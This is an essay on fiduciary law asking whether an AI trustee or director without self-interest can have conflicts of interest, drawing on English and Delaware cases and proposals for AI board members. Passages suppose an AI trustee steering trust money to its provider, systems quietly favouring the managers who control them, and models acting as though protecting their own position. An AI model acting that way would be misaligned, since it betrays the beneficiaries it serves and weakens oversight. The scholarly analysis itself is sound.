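# Can an AI trustee with no self-interest have a conflict of interest, and what does fiduciary duty then require?

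## What a trustee owes, and what counts as a conflict of interest

In a trust, one person, the trustee, owns and manages property for the benefit of another, the beneficiary. The settlor creates the trust and sets its terms. Families use trusts to pass on wealth, and many pension funds and charities use them to hold assets. Because trustees control property that they may not use for their own benefit, courts impose on them a duty of loyalty, which requires them to use their powers for the beneficiary and not for themselves or anyone else. Company directors, solicitors and some financial advisers owe the same duty. Lawyers call all of these people fiduciaries, meaning that they hold discretionary power over another person's affairs and owe that person loyalty.

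Some legal scholars argue that an AI system could make a trustee's decisions without conflicts of interest because it has no wealth, family or career. Judges developed the law of loyalty with human trustees in mind, so the argument has to start from what that law forbids and why trustees have so much power.

Suppose a man dies and leaves a shop and £200,000 in savings to his sister, on trust for his nine-year-old daughter, who will receive everything at 25. The sister becomes the legal owner, but the benefit belongs to her niece. The sister's name is on the title, the baker who rents the shop pays her, and only she can sign a contract to sell it. The father could not have known whether the baker would go out of business, what the roof would cost or what schooling his daughter would need over the next sixteen years. So instead of fixed instructions, he gave his sister discretion to sell, to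 reinvest and to spend money on the child's upbringing. At nine, his daughter is too young to supervise these decisions.

Loyalty is only one of the duties that come with this power. *AI and trusteeship* (Lloyd Brown, 2025) describes the others under English law. The duty of care requires the skill and prudence that are reasonable in the circumstances, and courts expect more of a professional trustee than of a relative. The duty of impartiality requires fairness between beneficiaries whose interests differ, such as one who takes the income now and one who takes the capital later. Trustees must follow the terms of the trust and distribute the property to the right people. They must also keep accurate accounts and show them to beneficiaries who ask, but they need not disclose their reasons for discretionary decisions. A trustee can breach any of these duties without acting out of self-interest.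 For example, an aunt who leaves £200,000 of trust money in a current account for sixteen years because she is timid has been careless but not disloyal.

### The no-conflict and no-profit rules

Courts enforce the duty of loyalty mainly through two rules. The no-conflict rule bars a fiduciary from acting, without consent, where interest and duty may conflict. The no-profit rule requires a fiduciary to hand over any unauthorised gain made from the position. Lord Herschell stated both rules in *Bray v Ford* (1896). He doubted that they rested on morality and thought they rested on the danger that, "human nature being what it is", interest may sway the fiduciary away from duty. The UK Supreme Court quoted the passage in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) as perhaps the most memorable account of the rules' purpose.

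The two rules overlap, but the no-conflict rule applies before anyone has gained anything, because it bars the aunt from certain positions. The no-profit rule applies once there is a gain, even if the conduct behind it was proper. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment in *Rukhadze*, held that the duty to hand over profits does not depend on an earlier breach. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows disagreed, regarding the handing over of profits as a remedy for a wrong, which a court must therefore find first.

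A trustee may depart from either rule with permission. The settlor can authorise a conflict in the trust deed, a beneficiary can consent to it, or a court can approve it in advance. Consent counts only if it is fully informed. In *Boulting v Association of Cinematograph, Television and Allied Technicians* (1963), Upjohn LJ held that the person consenting must understand what their legal rights are and that they are giving some of them up. A child of nine cannot give such consent, so permission would have to come from the deed or the court.

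### Liability without bad faith or loss

Courts trace this strictness to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease of a market's profits for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit. The landlord refused because he would have had to rely on the tenant's promise alone for the rent, and a child could not bind himself by such a promise. Landlords could normally seize a tenant's goods if the rent went unpaid, but this lease covered only the market's takings. After the refusal, of which there was clear evidence, the trustee took a new lease in his own name.

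Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and to account for the profits made since the renewal, and protected him against future liability under the lease. Lord King did not say there had been any fraud, and he accepted that it might seem hard that the trustee should be "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. But he was concerned that if a landlord's refusal left trustees free to take leases themselves, few would ever be renewed for beneficiaries. The landlord would not have dealt with the child on any terms, so the child lost nothing by the trustee's conduct and gained from the ruling a lease he could not have obtained for himself.

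In *Boardman v Phipps*, decided by the House of Lords in 1966 and reported in 1967, a beneficiary complained of conduct that had made the trust's beneficiaries richer. The trust held 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a private textile company that was doing badly. In December 1956 Thomas Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, a beneficiary and one of the settlor's sons, represented the trust's holding at the company's annual meeting. They tried to get Phipps elected to the board and failed. They concluded that somebody had to buy control of the company.

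The trust was not going to buy the shares. Mr Fox, an accountant and the most active of the three trustees, testified that he would not have considered buying them "under any circumstances". Andrew Hicks, in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, lists the other obstacles: the terms of the trust did not permit the purchase, a court was unlikely to authorise it, and the trust had no money to pay for it. Boardman and Phipps therefore used their own money and took the risk themselves. Over about two years of negotiation Boardman, who had told the company's chairman that he was acting for the trust, obtained detailed trading accounts and information about the company's factories in Coventry and Nuneaton and its property in Australia. He and Phipps eventually bought about 18,700 shares at prices of £3 and £4 10s. Boardman became chairman and sold the unprofitable parts of the business, and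 the company paid the proceeds to its shareholders. According to an encyclopaedia article on *Boardman v Phipps*, the trust gained £47,000 and the two men gained £75,000.

John Phipps, Tom's brother and another beneficiary, then sued for his five-eighteenths share of the profit. He won before the trial judge, before a unanimous Court of Appeal and, by three votes to two, in the House of Lords. Nobody alleged dishonesty. The defendants lost because they had obtained their information and their opportunity while acting for the trust, and the trustees had never given informed consent. Fox had been "only too glad" to see friendly owners take over, but he did not recall being asked for his consent, and one of his fellow trustees was over 80 and suffering from senility. The defendants were a solicitor and a family member, not trustees, but the courts treated them as fiduciaries because of what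 they had taken it upon themselves to do for the trust. That reasoning will matter to the question of who is responsible for an AI trustee.

Lord Upjohn, dissenting in *Phipps v Boardman*, accepted the no-conflict rule but required a "real sensible possibility" of conflict, not one that a lawyer could merely imagine. He saw none where the trust had neither the means nor the wish to buy the shares. Hicks notes that some of the judges who found against the defendants relied on the no-profit rule alone, while others relied on both rules. The no-profit rule was thus enough for liability without agreement that the defendants' interests had ever conflicted with the trust's.

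John Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, thinks the law is too strict, and uses *Boardman* as one example of how it deters conduct that would benefit beneficiaries. He mainly criticises the American rule that a trustee must act solely in the beneficiary's interest, along with its "no further inquiry" principle. If a trustee buys trust property for himself, for example, the beneficiary can have the sale cancelled, and the court will not ask whether the price was fair. Langbein would let the trustee defend the transaction by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. He argues that courts two centuries ago needed the strict rule because they were bad at finding facts, but that modern courts have proper procedures and modern trustees keep proper records.

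The defendants in *Rukhadze* made a related argument about modern procedure. They had held senior positions in a business that recovered assets for the family of a dead Georgian businessman, and they left to take the work for themselves. They asked the court to let a fiduciary keep any profit that he could have made without a breach of duty. All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs reasoned that such a defence would weaken the rule's deterrent effect, which depends on fiduciaries being certain that they will have to give up the profit. The trial judge had found bad faith, unlike in *Boardman*, but still allowed the defendants 25 per cent of their $179 million profit for their work and skill, which left about $134 million to pay. English courts thus soften the rule by reducing the amount owed, without changing the test for liability.

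A trustee cannot defend a breach of the no-profit rule by proving that its motive was honest or that the beneficiary did well. Showing that an AI trustee has no self-interest therefore answers the worry about temptation, but it does not show that nobody has made an unauthorised gain from the trust.

### Three kinds of conflict

People use "conflict of interest" for several situations that call for different treatment. The aunt and the shop can illustrate each of them.

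The plainest conflict involves the trustee's own interest. The aunt would like to own the shop, and as trustee she could sell it to herself. She has reason to want a low price but a duty to get a high one. She has this conflict even if she is scrupulous and pays the full market value. *Keech* and *Boardman* both concern conflicts of this kind, and Lord Herschell's remark about human nature fits this kind best.

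A trustee can also be disloyal by using the property to serve a third party's interest. Suppose the aunt's employer needs premises and presses her to let the shop to it at half the usual rent. If she agrees, she is disloyal even if she gains nothing. Under the definition of a fiduciary that English courts cite most often, from Millett LJ in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew*, a fiduciary may not use the position to benefit himself or "a third person" unless the person to whom he owes loyalty has knowingly agreed. Lord Leggatt's formulation in *Rukhadze* is at least as broad. It forbids using the principal's property, information or opportunities for the fiduciary's own benefit or for any unauthorised purpose. On either wording, the wrong lies in where the benefit goes, so a trustee can commit it without wanting anything.

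A trustee can also have a conflict of duties. Suppose the aunt is also trustee for a nephew, whose trust is looking for a shop to buy. Every extra pound on the price helps her niece and costs her nephew. She has no favourite, gains nothing and is under no outside pressure, but she cannot press for both the highest price and the lowest.

Something close to this happened in *Mothew* itself. A solicitor acted both for a couple buying a house for £73,000 and for the building society lending them £59,000 of it, according to the Estates Gazette's report of *Bristol & West Building Society v Mothew*. The lender wanted to know whether the buyers were borrowing the balance elsewhere. They had arranged further borrowing, but the solicitor unwittingly told the lender that they had not, according to a digest of the decision. He admitted negligence, but the Court of Appeal found no breach of trust. A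 fiduciary who owes duties to two people and fails one of them through carelessness breaches the duty of care. The solicitor would have been disloyal if he had knowingly hidden the borrowing from the lender to help the buyers.

These situations do not all have the same remedy. If the aunt has nothing to gain, the conflict with her own interest disappears. Her employer's interest remains a danger as long as the employer can influence her decisions. The conflict between niece and nephew remains however selfless she is, and she can escape it only by giving up one of the two roles, obtaining proper consent or asking a court to decide.

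### What a court can do about disloyalty

A disloyal trustee faces four main remedies, and they assume different things about the trustee.

The remedy most closely tied to the no-profit rule is the surrender of profits. The court measures what the fiduciary gained, not what the beneficiary lost, so the remedy is not compensation. English law goes further and treats the profit as belonging to the beneficiary from the moment the fiduciary receives it, so the fiduciary holds it on a constructive trust. The UK Supreme Court applies this to bribes and secret commissions as well as to profits like Boardman's. All of this presupposes a trustee who can receive something and keep it. If the trustee can own nothing, someone else must hold any gain, and the beneficiary needs a legal basis for a claim against them.

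Compensation requires the trustee to cover the beneficiary's loss with the trustee's own money. In a case Langbein cites, over the estate of the painter Mark Rothko, a New York court ordered executors with a conflict of interest to pay damages that reflected the later rise in value of the paintings they had sold. The beneficiary can recover only as much as the assets or insurance of the person ordered to pay will cover.

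Setting a transaction aside depends less on the trustee's wealth. Only the beneficiary may choose whether to cancel a sale made under a conflict of interest or let it stand because it turned out well. If the aunt has sold the shop to herself, cancelling the sale returns it to the trust. If she has leased it cheaply to her employer, the court must be able to make an order against the employer, and her own wealth hardly matters.

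Removal assumes less about the trustee than any other remedy, because a court can replace even a trustee that has no money. It protects the beneficiary from the trustee's future decisions but does not repair any harm done by past ones.

If a trustee owned nothing, beneficiaries therefore could not recover profits or compensation, at least from the trustee itself. Brown objects more broadly that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can hold it accountable for a breach, and the human trustee who relied on it remains liable. Those who favour AI trustees can reply that a system with no self-interest would not have renewed the market lease for itself or bought the shares in Lester & Harris. If they are right, and a conflict with the trustee's own interest is impossible, how much of this law would still apply?

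## Proposals to appoint an AI as trustee or independent director

The case for an AI trustee rests on what a human trustee has and an AI system lacks. At its strongest it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A trustee has a conflict of interest, in the conventional sense, when its own wealth, personal attachments or career could distort a judgment it owes to the beneficiary.
2. An AI system owns no property, so no transaction can enrich it.
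3. It has no family or friends, so it has nobody to favour.
4. It has no career, so it has no reason to please the people who appoint, promote or dismiss trustees.
5. An AI trustee therefore has no conventional conflict of interest.

The conclusion follows from the premises. An AI system managing the shop in the aunt's place could not want the building for itself, and her employer could not threaten its job. But the premises cover only the trustee's own reasons for disloyalty. If the employer had supplied the system and written its instructions, the employer could have got its lease at half the usual rent without tempting or threatening anyone. The conflict between the niece and the nephew also remains, because it never depended on what the trustee wanted.

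Some of the premises may not stay true. An AI system owns nothing because the law does not let it, and a legislature could change that. Allowing ownership might even be sensible, because a system with its own fund could compensate beneficiaries for its mistakes, but the system would then have something to lose. Although a system has no career in the usual sense, its provider can retrain or withdraw it, and experiments could test whether language models act as though they had a position to protect.

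Supporters can conclude from the argument either that an AI trustee cannot have a conflict of interest (the absolute claim) or that it would have fewer conflicts than a human trustee and that people could correct them more easily (the comparative claim). One AI trustee that steered trust money to its provider would refute the absolute claim but not the comparative one, which depends on how often AI and human trustees go wrong, how much they cost beneficiaries and how soon someone notices. The no-conflict rule would be unnecessary for AI trustees if the absolute claim were true, but if only the comparative claim is true, beneficiaries still need the rule for the conflicts that remain.

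### Friendship in the boardroom

Much of the argument is about company directors. Shareholders of large American companies rely on independent directors, who have no significant financial or family ties to the managers, to judge deals in which a manager has a personal stake. The New York Stock Exchange's listing rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set standards for independence. Jack Resnick argues in *The Independence Illusion* (2026) that directors can meet all of these standards and still be too close to the people they monitor.

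Resnick takes his examples from Delaware, where most large American public companies are incorporated. The directors of Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, approved the $300 million purchase of Tidal, a struggling music streaming service that belonged to Dorsey's friend, the rapper Jay-Z. Shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the case even though it called the purchase "by all accounts, a terrible business decision". Resnick thinks the court applied the law correctly, because in Delaware friendship alone does not disqualify a director. He traces that position to *Beam v Stewart*, an earlier case in which the court held that moving in the same social circle was not enough.

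Courts have found other friendships close enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. In *Sandys v Pincus*, the majority of the Delaware Supreme Court inferred an "extremely close, personal bond" from a director's shared ownership of a private aeroplane with the man whose conduct was at issue. A dissenting judge thought the complaint contained too little to support that inference. In a case about the company Sanchez, the same court disqualified a director who had been friends with an interested party for fifty years and also depended on him financially. In *Tornetta v Musk*, a lower court found that some Tesla directors were not independent of Elon Musk, citing family holidays and very large investments alongside him. Resnick concludes that judges rely on impressions to distinguish friendships that sway a director from those that do not.

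Resnick also argues that the problem persists because "selection itself creates dependence". He cites the legal scholar Victor Brudney, who observed that companies rarely appoint independent directors without management's prior approval. The people who reach boards therefore tend to be those who have cultivated managers, and no disclosure form can change that.

These cases show that directors' friendships matter and that courts treat them unevenly. Resnick chose them to illustrate an argument, so they do not show how often a friendship changes a vote. Judges found the directors too close in three of the five, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the law is ineffective. The Tidal purchase also involves two different faults. Directors who defer to a founder out of friendship have a problem of loyalty, while directors who misjudge the value of a music service have failed in care or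 simply made a mistake. Having no friends would help an AI director avoid the first fault but not the second.

Christopher Bruner (2022) defends the close judicial scrutiny of directors' friendships that Resnick regards as a defect. In *Artificially Intelligent Boards and the Future of Delaware Corporate Law*, he argues that people who expect AI to displace directors exaggerate the technology and overlook how heavily Delaware relies on nuanced rulings about loyalty by a specialist court. He does expect AI to affect company law in another way. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law. If AI does that monitoring well and cheaply, courts may eventually require directors to use it.

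### What Li, Reyes and Gudkov propose

Resnick takes his remedy from Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), which proposes that AI systems should serve as independent directors alongside human ones. Li, a law professor, argues that term limits, outside audits and fuller disclosure have failed to produce truly independent directors. She builds on Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson's suggestion that a company could hire another firm to do its board's work. In her view, their plan did not solve the problem of independence, partly because human bias remained. She argues that an AI director would solve it and would also reduce shareholders' costs of overseeing managers.

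Resnick calls the logic of her proposal "almost tautological", since real independence requires a director who is incapable of relationships, and only something non-human meets that description. This is, or nearly is, the claim that an AI director cannot have a conflict of interest. Li is more cautious. She would impose duties of care and loyalty on AI directors, at standards similar to those for humans, with some differences because the director is an algorithm. The duty of loyalty would be pointless if an AI director could not be disloyal. She also lists bias and the "illusion of objectivity" among the criticisms her proposal must answer. The independence she has in mind is best understood as freedom from managers' friendship and patronage. An AI director could still be subject to other influences, including its supplier's. It comes from a company with customers to please, as Bainbridge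 and Henderson's hired board would.

Li asks whether an AI can achieve the purposes for which the law appoints fiduciaries, and sets aside whether it fits the traditional theory of what a fiduciary is. She borrows from Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who has written about AI judges and argued that society needs compassionate judgments but does not need the judges themselves to be compassionate. Her answer to the objection that loyalty is a state of mind, which a machine may lack, is that loyalty depends on which decisions the system makes and whom they benefit.

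Anselmo Reyes makes the proposal closest to the aunt's situation. In *Trust Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, he concludes that an AI should be able to act as an "acceptable trustee" of an express trust, one that a settlor creates on purpose, like the father's trust of the shop. He rejects the view that AI is unsuited to discretionary trusts, in which the trustee chooses how much each beneficiary receives. He expects more difficulty with constructive trusts, such as those courts impose on bribes, but thinks legal reform may deal with that difficulty. Brown, who opposes the idea, reports that Reyes expects AI trustees to be cheaper and more consistent than humans. Reyes would have human "protectors" assist them and would leave programming errors to remedies in contract.

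A protector is someone the trust deed gives powers over the trustee, such as vetoing decisions or replacing the trustee. The father could have named a family friend as protector, with power to stop an AI trustee from selling the shop. A contract claim over faulty software is less help to his daughter, because the buyer would normally bring it and she did not buy the software. Unless the contract or the law gave her a claim of her own, she would depend on the buyer to sue.

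Li also wants human supervision. According to Brown, she insists on keeping "a human in the loop", and in her own summary, human directors weigh an AI director's contributions and act on the most effective ones. This supervision guards against errors, but it weakens the argument from selflessness because the supervisors have interests of their own. The protector has friends and money, and the human directors have careers. If an AI director recommends rejecting the purchase of Tidal and a board of Dorsey's friends may ignore the recommendation, friendship has as much influence on the decision as before. The more power a proposal gives the human supervisors, the more it needs the ordinary law on conflicts of interest to govern them.

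Aleksei Gudkov's *On Fiduciary Relationship with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020) finds that people can form "conditional" fiduciary relationships with autonomous systems, either by unilaterally recognising the system as a fiduciary or by authorising it through consent. Brown reports that Gudkov likens such a system to a "quasi-person". On this account, the person who relies on the system can create the relationship by a declaration, which reverses the usual reasoning. In *Boardman*, the courts looked at what the solicitor had taken it upon himself to do for the trust and held him to it, whether or not anyone had appointed him. A user's declaration does not free the system from any interests its provider has built into it, though Gudkov's account may describe how people will come to treat AI advisers.

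### Conscience and judgment

Brown rejects all three proposals. He accepts that trustees may use AI for what he calls operational work, such as keeping records, calculating entitlements and analysing markets, but he argues that decisions involving discretion must stay with humans. Part of his reasoning rests on current law. The Trustee Act 2000 allows English trustees to delegate certain functions to agents, nominees and custodians, and Brown argues that the Act assumes these are legal persons who can bear responsibility. This is a fair warning to a trustee who is thinking of leaving decisions to a chatbot today, but a weaker answer to Li and Reyes, who both accept that the law may have to change.

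His deeper objection is that trusteeship depends on human conscience. He says the no-conflict and no-profit rules have a moral dimension that attaches to the trustee's conscience, and he cites *Bray v Ford*, *Keech* and *Boardman*. These are awkward authorities for him, because Lord Herschell doubted in *Bray* that the rules rested on morality, and the defendants in *Boardman* lost although they were honest. A court applying the no-profit rule does not examine the trustee's conscience, so a trustee without one could still comply with the rule or break it. Conscience matters more where the law leaves the trustee a free choice, such as how much to spend on a child's schooling, because courts seldom second-guess an honest decision of that kind. The beneficiary then depends on the trustee caring about the right things. Li would reply that good decisions are enough, whatever produces them.

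Brown makes several confident claims about whether an AI can make good decisions. One concerns *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), which established that trustees selling property must get the best price they can, although they may sometimes refuse a higher offer. Brown suggests that an AI might simply accept the highest bid, even if the bidder had money troubles that could delay or wreck the sale. He concludes that such decisions remain "beyond AI's reach".

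Another of his examples is *Lloyds Bank plc v Duker* (1987). A man left 999 of the 1,000 shares in a hotel company. His wife was entitled to 46/80 of them and five other people to the rest. After she died, the man who inherited her estate asked the trustees to transfer her portion to him. That would have given him about 574 shares, a majority holding, which is worth more per share than a minority one because it carries control. He would have received more than 46/80 of the value, so the court had the shares sold on the open market. Brown says AI cannot currently make determinations like this.

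Brown does not test that claim. His sources are judgments, statutes, textbooks and other scholars' articles, and he reports no case in which anyone gave a trustee's problem to an AI system and examined the answer. The reasoning in *Duker* combines simple arithmetic with a principle that a judge can put in a sentence, so a language model could plausibly follow it. Someone could find out by writing new problems of the same type and asking trust lawyers to mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The problems would have to be new because the famous cases may be in a model's training data. The only comparison of performance that Brown cites is from medicine, where he notes that AI can read X-rays and other scans with high accuracy, often better than humans.

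Brown may still be right about particular systems. He points out that language models can produce false statements and that users often cannot see how a model reached its answer. A good average score would not be enough to address these concerns, because a trustee who gets 99 decisions right and then gives the shop to the wrong person has done serious harm. These concerns justify demanding reliability, but they apply more to some systems than to others, so they do not support a permanent bar on AI trustees.

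Robert Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* argues that nobody should let an autonomous system run a business if the law cannot apply duty and accountability to it. Rhee calls an AI manager that cannot fulfil a manager's core legal duty a "nonstarter". On this view, even a system that made flawless decisions could be unfit for office, because the firm's owners and customers would have nobody to hold to account if it failed. Rhee therefore asks whether an AI could take on and satisfy the duties that human fiduciaries owe to a firm and its owners. Anyone who relies on the absolute claim will think this question unimportant, since a trustee that cannot be disloyal need not answer for disloyalty, but the question is essential to the comparative claim because some disloyalty will remain.

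### Who chooses and controls the system

Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche raised the objection that bears most directly on selflessness before Li made his proposal. *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020) criticises scholars who expect technology to solve the problems of company boards. The "tech nirvana fallacy" means comparing supposedly perfect machines with fallible humans. Enriques and Zetzsche think this comparison leaves out the people behind the machine. In their view, the conflicts of interest that matter are those of the people who select or control a company's technology, because the technology carries those conflicts with it.

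When managers' interests differ from shareholders', a company's software will tend to favour the managers, even if nobody has written dishonest code. Suppliers write software to sell it, and managers have a large say in what the company buys because the head of technology in most companies reports to the chief executive or the finance director. Suppliers know this and build products that suit the managers.

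Enriques and Zetzsche's main illustration is executive pay. Suppose a board buys a program to design the chief executive's pay package. If the consultants and committees who now set pay are too generous, a program that works from their practices will be too generous as well. Enriques and Zetzsche expect the package to be "perfect" only in the sense that the program will have processed all the information in the way that best suits the people who control it. Managers also decide much of what information the program receives. Experienced directors have learned to question a chief executive's figures, but they may find it harder to question figures from a machine they believe is objective, and so could serve the managers' purposes without suspecting it.

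Resnick anticipates part of this. He acknowledges the objection that an AI system will reflect its designers' biases, but answers that it should be compared with existing directors, not with a perfect one. Human directors, he argues, have biases that they cannot describe, while people can audit, test and improve an AI system in a way that they cannot correct a director's friendships. This replaces his absolute claim with a comparative one, which strengthens his case.

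The comparative claim is most persuasive when applied to testing. An auditor could present an AI director with the Tidal purchase, then present it again with a different owner's name in place of Jay-Z's, and compare the votes. The auditor could repeat this a thousand times with small changes. Nobody can do that with a human board, whose members would remember the first vote and have reason to appear consistent. The method works even if nobody can follow the system's internal workings, which makes opaque reasoning less of a concern, but the auditor needs access to the system and must think of the right changes to try.

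Patching, however, requires someone with both the power and the wish to change the system. If the managers control the system and it favours them, they have no reason to correct it, and the same access would let them make it favour them more. Resnick's point about human directors applies here too. If being selected by managers makes a person dependent on them, it is hard to see why a system they select would be any more independent. The law can also deal with a friendship without patching it, by keeping the friend from deciding, as the Delaware judges did when they refused to treat the co-owner of an aeroplane as independent.

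Both sides use the collapse of Enron as an example. Resnick compares AI directors with Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron's accounts. In his account, the auditors made the important judgment about the accounts but were not directly accountable to shareholders until Congress extended liability to them. He thinks AI directors are now outside the law in a similar way. Enriques and Zetzsche cite Arthur Andersen because Enron's executives successfully pressured it to ignore their accounting practices. A client can influence an outside expert even when they are not friends. The liability that Resnick admires also worked on firms that had money and reputations to lose.

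Enriques and Zetzsche agree with proponents that a machine should have to match humans, not be perfect, but they doubt that machines would meet that standard. Some of their reasons are dated. In 2020, they argued that an algorithm with fixed yes-or-no rules could not handle incomplete laws or unclear ethical norms, but today's language models do not work by such rules. Technical progress does not weaken their argument about control in the same way, because a more capable system can also be better at serving its controller's interests.

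Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning, because they had no AI directors to study and inferred from incentives how suppliers and managers would behave. They do cite a study of a Facebook advertising algorithm that its designers meant to treat men and women alike. It showed advertisements for science and engineering courses to more men, because it charged advertisers more to reach women and a given budget therefore bought more male viewers. That result supports the narrower point that a system can favour one group even though nobody intended it to and the system gains nothing. The record of banks and investment firms can show more directly whether owners' commercial interests influence automated advice.

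Enriques and Zetzsche allow one exception to their objection. In *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), a short version of the article, they write that machines might solve the core problems of corporate governance once humans gave up control of companies to them, though by then "humans will have more pressing issues to worry about". The remark is partly a joke, but it exposes a difficulty for the comparative claim. People who can correct a system can also influence it, and if they give up that influence to make the system independent, they can no longer patch it. Supporters of AI trustees therefore have to say who may change the system, on whose behalf and under whose supervision.

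For now, Enriques and Zetzsche would leave that supervision to human directors, who can be held accountable for a breach. They want board committees to oversee the technology companies use for their own governance, and want companies to disclose their arrangements for it. Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani (2026) also rely on human directors, because they argue that judgment cannot be automated. They would give directors a duty of "AI due care" and a duty of "AI loyalty oversight".

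### An AI member on a Kazakh board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which manages the state's holdings in large national companies, has put an AI system called SKAI on its board. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund presented SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents the fund has accumulated. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio.

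SKAI took part in its first board meeting that October. Olzhas Bektenov, the country's prime minister, chaired the meeting, and the directors discussed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. The fund's account of the meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), and the government's, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, both repeat that SKAI has voting rights. The fund's original announcement does not explain how SKAI casts a vote, whether its vote counts equally with a human director's, or who may change the system between meetings. The fund's *Board of Directors* page lists SKAI as a board member but gives the title "Independent Director" to only four of the seven humans.

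SKAI fits the argument from selflessness because it has no shares in Kazakhtelecom, no friends in the government and no hope of reappointment. But the fund itself is developing a wider set of AI tools under the same name, as its chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who also sits on the board, explained in *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, a government report. Nothing the fund has published suggests that SKAI favours the fund's managers. However, an independent director is supposed to monitor those managers, and they run the organisation that develops SKAI and holds the documents it analyses.

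## Bank trustees and robo-advisers: the owner's interest

Like an AI director, a bank or trust company has no friends or family to favour, and such companies have managed other people's trusts for about a century. Their employees have careers and friends, but the trustee is the company itself. If the father had appointed a bank instead of his sister, the trustee would have had no personal reason to live above the shop.

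The bank would have had other reasons to take an interest in the trust, because banks take deposits, lend money and sell investments, and the daughter's £200,000 could be useful to all three businesses. Langbein points out that no such trustees existed in the early nineteenth century, when English and American courts settled the rule that a trustee must act solely in the beneficiary's interest. Trustees then served as a matter of honour and seldom had a commercial interest in the property. Corporate trustees brought professional skill, but also conflicts that private trustees did not have.

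### Deposits and in-house funds

One of these conflicts arises when a bank holds trust money that it has not yet invested, say $50,000. If the bank deposits the money with itself, it is borrowing from the trust, because a bank deposit is a loan to the bank. It can then lend the money to other customers at a higher rate and keep the difference. Under the sole-interest rule, a trustee may not borrow from the trust even at a fair rate. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, an influential 1959 summary of American law, therefore treated this "self-deposit" as a breach of trust, but noted that some states had passed statutes allowing it.

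Langbein thinks those statutes were sensible. He doubts that Citicorp, when it acts as trustee, should have to do the trust's banking at Chase, since the trust would pay for the inconvenience. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that American states can adopt, now exempts deposits in a regulated bank that the trustee operates. The old danger was that a bank would leave trust money in accounts that paid no interest and keep what the money earned. In 2005, Langbein thought this danger was largely gone, because banks had begun to pay interest on more accounts and trustees had a duty to earn a return even on money they held briefly.

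Investment funds raise a similar problem. Under American law, trustees are expected to spread trust money across many investments, and a small trust can afford to do so only by pooling its money with others. In the early twentieth century, banks made mortgage loans, divided them into pieces and sold the pieces to the trusts they managed. A bank bore the risk on each loan until it had sold all the pieces, so it had a reason to sell them to the trusts whether or not they were suitable. Most courts allowed the practice anyway, because beneficiaries were better off with a share in many mortgages than with one whole mortgage.

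Mutual funds, which pool money from the general public, later replaced these arrangements. If Morgan Stanley is trustee and buys funds run by Vanguard, an unrelated company, it has no conflict. If it buys Morgan Stanley funds, it can earn fees from both the trust and the fund. Nearly every American state has passed a statute allowing this. Under the Uniform Trust Code, courts do not presume that such a purchase involves a conflict, but the trustee must still put beneficiaries first and compare its fund's costs and performance with those of competitors. According to Langbein, a trustee breaches its duties of loyalty and prudence if it stays with its own fund when that fund is persistently and materially worse than similar ones. He also notes that several banks made significant payments after beneficiaries sued them for moving trusts into in-house funds without regard to the beneficiaries'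 interests.

Langbein concedes that banks promoted and benefited from the statutes that let them profit from their trusts. But he denies that lobbying alone explains the statutes, because "institutional trustees do not own state legislatures". He points out that banks did not get rid of other rules they disliked, such as the higher standard of care for professional trustees, and that the US Department of Labor, which he thinks the industry influences less, has allowed a similar practice in pension plans since 1977. He also discloses that he has consulted for a large mutual fund organisation and helped to draft the relevant part of the Uniform Trust Code. The banks' failure to get everything they wanted is some evidence that legislators saw merit in this exception. Comparing what trusts paid and earned in the banks' own funds and in outside funds would give better evidence.

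### Sole interest or best interest

Langbein concludes that the exceptions now cover so much of what professional trustees do that the sole-interest rule no longer describes American practice. This supports his proposal for a best-interest test, which would let a trustee with a conflict defend the transaction on its merits. Courts would still presume a breach, and the trustee's honest belief would not be enough to rebut that, because the test would be what a prudent trustee in the same position would have thought at the time. Langbein would also make a trustee pay the reasonable costs of a beneficiary who sued if the trustee could sensibly have asked a court for approval in advance and did not.

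He expects this change to help mainly amateurs. An aunt who didn't know the rule and bought the shop at a fair price could keep it if the sale was good for her niece. A bank already has lawyers, statutory exceptions and the option of going to court first.

The argument against his test is that beneficiaries may never learn enough to bring a claim. Langbein himself notes that, unlike dissatisfied shareholders, they usually cannot sell their interest, and that they can usually remove a trustee only for cause. The strict rule gives them a claim as soon as they discover the conflict. Under his test they also win unless the trustee justifies its conduct, but a trustee with better records and more money has a better chance of persuading the court. The test therefore works best when someone outside the firm can find out what the alternatives would have earned.

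### How Schwab's robo-adviser set its cash

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks clients about their goals and risk tolerance, chooses their investments and adjusts the holdings automatically. The Charles Schwab Corporation, an American brokerage company that also owns a bank, launched one called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015. American investment advisers are fiduciaries, so the parts of Schwab that gave the advice owed loyalty to their clients, even though Schwab was not a trustee.

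The service kept part of each client's account in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the lower interest it paid clients. This was close to the self-deposit that Langbein had described ten years earlier.

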